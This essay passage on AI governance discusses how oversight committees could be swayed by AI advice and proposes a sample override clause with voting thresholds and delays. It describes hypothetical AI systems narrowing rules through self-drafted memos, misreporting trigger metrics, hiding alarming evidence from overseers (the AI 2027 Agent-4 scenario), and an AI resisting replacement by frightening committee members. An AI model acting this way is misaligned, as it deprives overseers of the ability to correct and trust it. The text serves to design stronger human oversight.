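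An AI may be able to sway people without arguing. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect.

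These puzzles and scans had known answers, so the researchers could count the mistakes. A committee often won't learn whether it was right to restart a project, which makes excessive deference harder to notice and correct.

Interpretation could also weaken the rule, even if the committee rejects every proposed override. Rules on self-improvement contain vague phrases such as "significantly more capable" and "safety research". Somebody has to explain how they apply to a particular model, and an AI that knows the research will often write the first draft. Suppose it writes a 40-page memo concluding that a model trained from an older one isn't "new", so no waiting period applies. Each step of the argument may be defensible, and a busy committee may approve the memo without testing the conclusion. The next memo can then cite that approval as a precedent. After several such decisions, the rule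 could apply to almost nothing, even though its wording hasn't changed.

To prevent this, people could write the definitions before any particular model depends on them, and treat any narrowing of a definition as an override. They should also preserve the original text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to change the report, so it published one review of the report as received and another that allowed for the expected changes. It advised readers to refer to the first. A committee could similarly judge each case by the definitions in force when the trigger fired.

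Finally, the AI may supply the number that decides whether the rule is triggered. For example, Anthropic's automation index, the source of the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" at the second-highest level, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

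An agreement might require work to stop when the index reaches 30%. If the AI failed to recognise one in five of the tasks it had led, a true share of 32.5% would appear as 26%, and work would continue. This could be an honest mistake, since anyone could misread a vague Slack thread. The AI could also overcount and cause a needless stop. People could estimate the error by rating a random sample of the same records themselves. Campbell reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation.

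Incident triggers have the same weakness, because the committee might never hear of a serious incident if the developer's monitoring systems missed it. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of them to people.

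A designer can reduce this dependence by including measurements that need no AI judgement. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, which accountants could calculate from invoices and payroll. That share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it should supplement the other measurements. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that evidence on research automation now comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures, so outsiders would also need a right to see the accounts.

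In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI called Agent-4. The AI does much of the company's research and may be working against it, but the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one version of the story the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so the outcome depends on two members' votes.

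When the committee continues, Agent-4 builds a successor that understands which evidence would alarm the members and makes sure they never see it. When the committee slows down, staff cut the link between Agent-4's copies, question them separately and catch them contradicting one another. They then shut Agent-4 down and go back to an older model. If either choice had required seven votes, neither side would have had enough, and the default would have applied. An AI this capable might have won over the committee before any vote. If so, people need to settle the override procedure before they have such an adviser.

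### A model override clause

The following clause is a sketch for a company whose rule has stopped its work and whose oversight committee has ten members. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. Any three members may propose an override together. Managers and AI systems may not propose one.
2. Work resumes only if eight members vote for it. An absence counts as a vote against.
3. The vote takes place at least 14 days after the proposal.
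4. Members may rely only on evidence that people have produced or reproduced without the AI under review or closely related models.
5. Each member who votes to resume must write down their own reasons, and the company must publish them before work restarts.
6. Any two members may stop work at once for 30 days. They may not repeat the stop on the same evidence, but a majority may extend it.
7. An override covers one named project and expires after 60 days. Renewing it requires a new proposal and a new vote.

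The first term keeps managers and their AI from putting the same request to the committee until it agrees. It also identifies the people responsible. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the power to override an AI in a governing role must rest with identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. By that standard, a committee that cannot understand a proposal without the AI's help should not approve it. In an emergency, though, the engineers who first see that a repair is needed must find three members willing to act.

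Requiring a larger majority makes it harder to win an override by persuading a few people. Suppose that each of ten members has an independent 30% chance of supporting a bad override, and that the AI's arguments raise this to 40%. The chance that the override passes then rises from 4.7% to 16.6% if six votes are enough, and from about 0.2% to 1.2% if eight are needed. But the members would all hear the same arguments, so their votes wouldn't be independent, and a memo that convinced one might convince eight. Requiring eight votes also lets three stubborn or absent members block a repair that everyone else considers urgent.

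The delay gives people time to discover that an emergency is false. Suppose that one proposed override in five is a mistake that would do 100 units of harm, and that a 14-day delay gives the committee an even chance of finding the mistake. The delay then prevents 10 units of harm on average. If each day of waiting does 0.5 units of harm when the override is justified, the delay causes an average of $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 14 = 5.6$ units of harm, so it is worthwhile. If each day does 2 units of harm, the average is 22.4, and the committee should wait no more than about six days, even if it could find mistakes just as reliably in that time. In the hospital example, the company could limit the damage by withdrawing the flawed model while it waited, since that would not require an override.

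The rule on evidence addresses the danger that the AI will supply both the argument for restarting work and the data that seem to confirm it. People have to repeat any test that the AI suggests, using tools it didn't build. The rule excludes closely related models because they might share the AI's flaws. In a real emergency, this rule may have the most serious drawback of any term, because people could need weeks to reproduce a result that the AI found in an hour, and might never reproduce it if the research has become too complicated. Work would then stay stopped even if the AI was right.

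Published reasons create the audience costs that Lohmann describes. If members write the reasons themselves, reviewers can later see who relied on which claim and check whether it was true. Writing the reasons takes only a few hours, but publishing them could reveal a security weakness before the company repairs it. An independent inspector could hold the sensitive details until publication is safe. Members might also hesitate to sign a justified override because they fear a lawsuit.

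The sixth term, like the one-way rule for AI advice, makes stopping easier than resuming, so that people can act on a warning before a divided committee can meet. But an AI that doesn't want to be replaced could exploit this by frightening only two members. The ban on repeating a stop without new evidence limits that tactic to one month at a time. A needless stop could still interrupt useful work, so neither members nor managers should be able to use this power to halt an urgent repair the committee has already approved, unless new evidence shows that the repair itself is dangerous.

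The expiry date keeps an exception from becoming the new rule. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. The date applies to the override, not to the underlying rule. Rosendorff and Milner think putting an expiry date on a whole trade agreement is more costly than giving it an escape clause. A 60-day limit could still interrupt an unfinished repair. Because every renewal needs 14 days' notice, the committee would have to propose one by day 46, when it might not yet know whether the repair was working.
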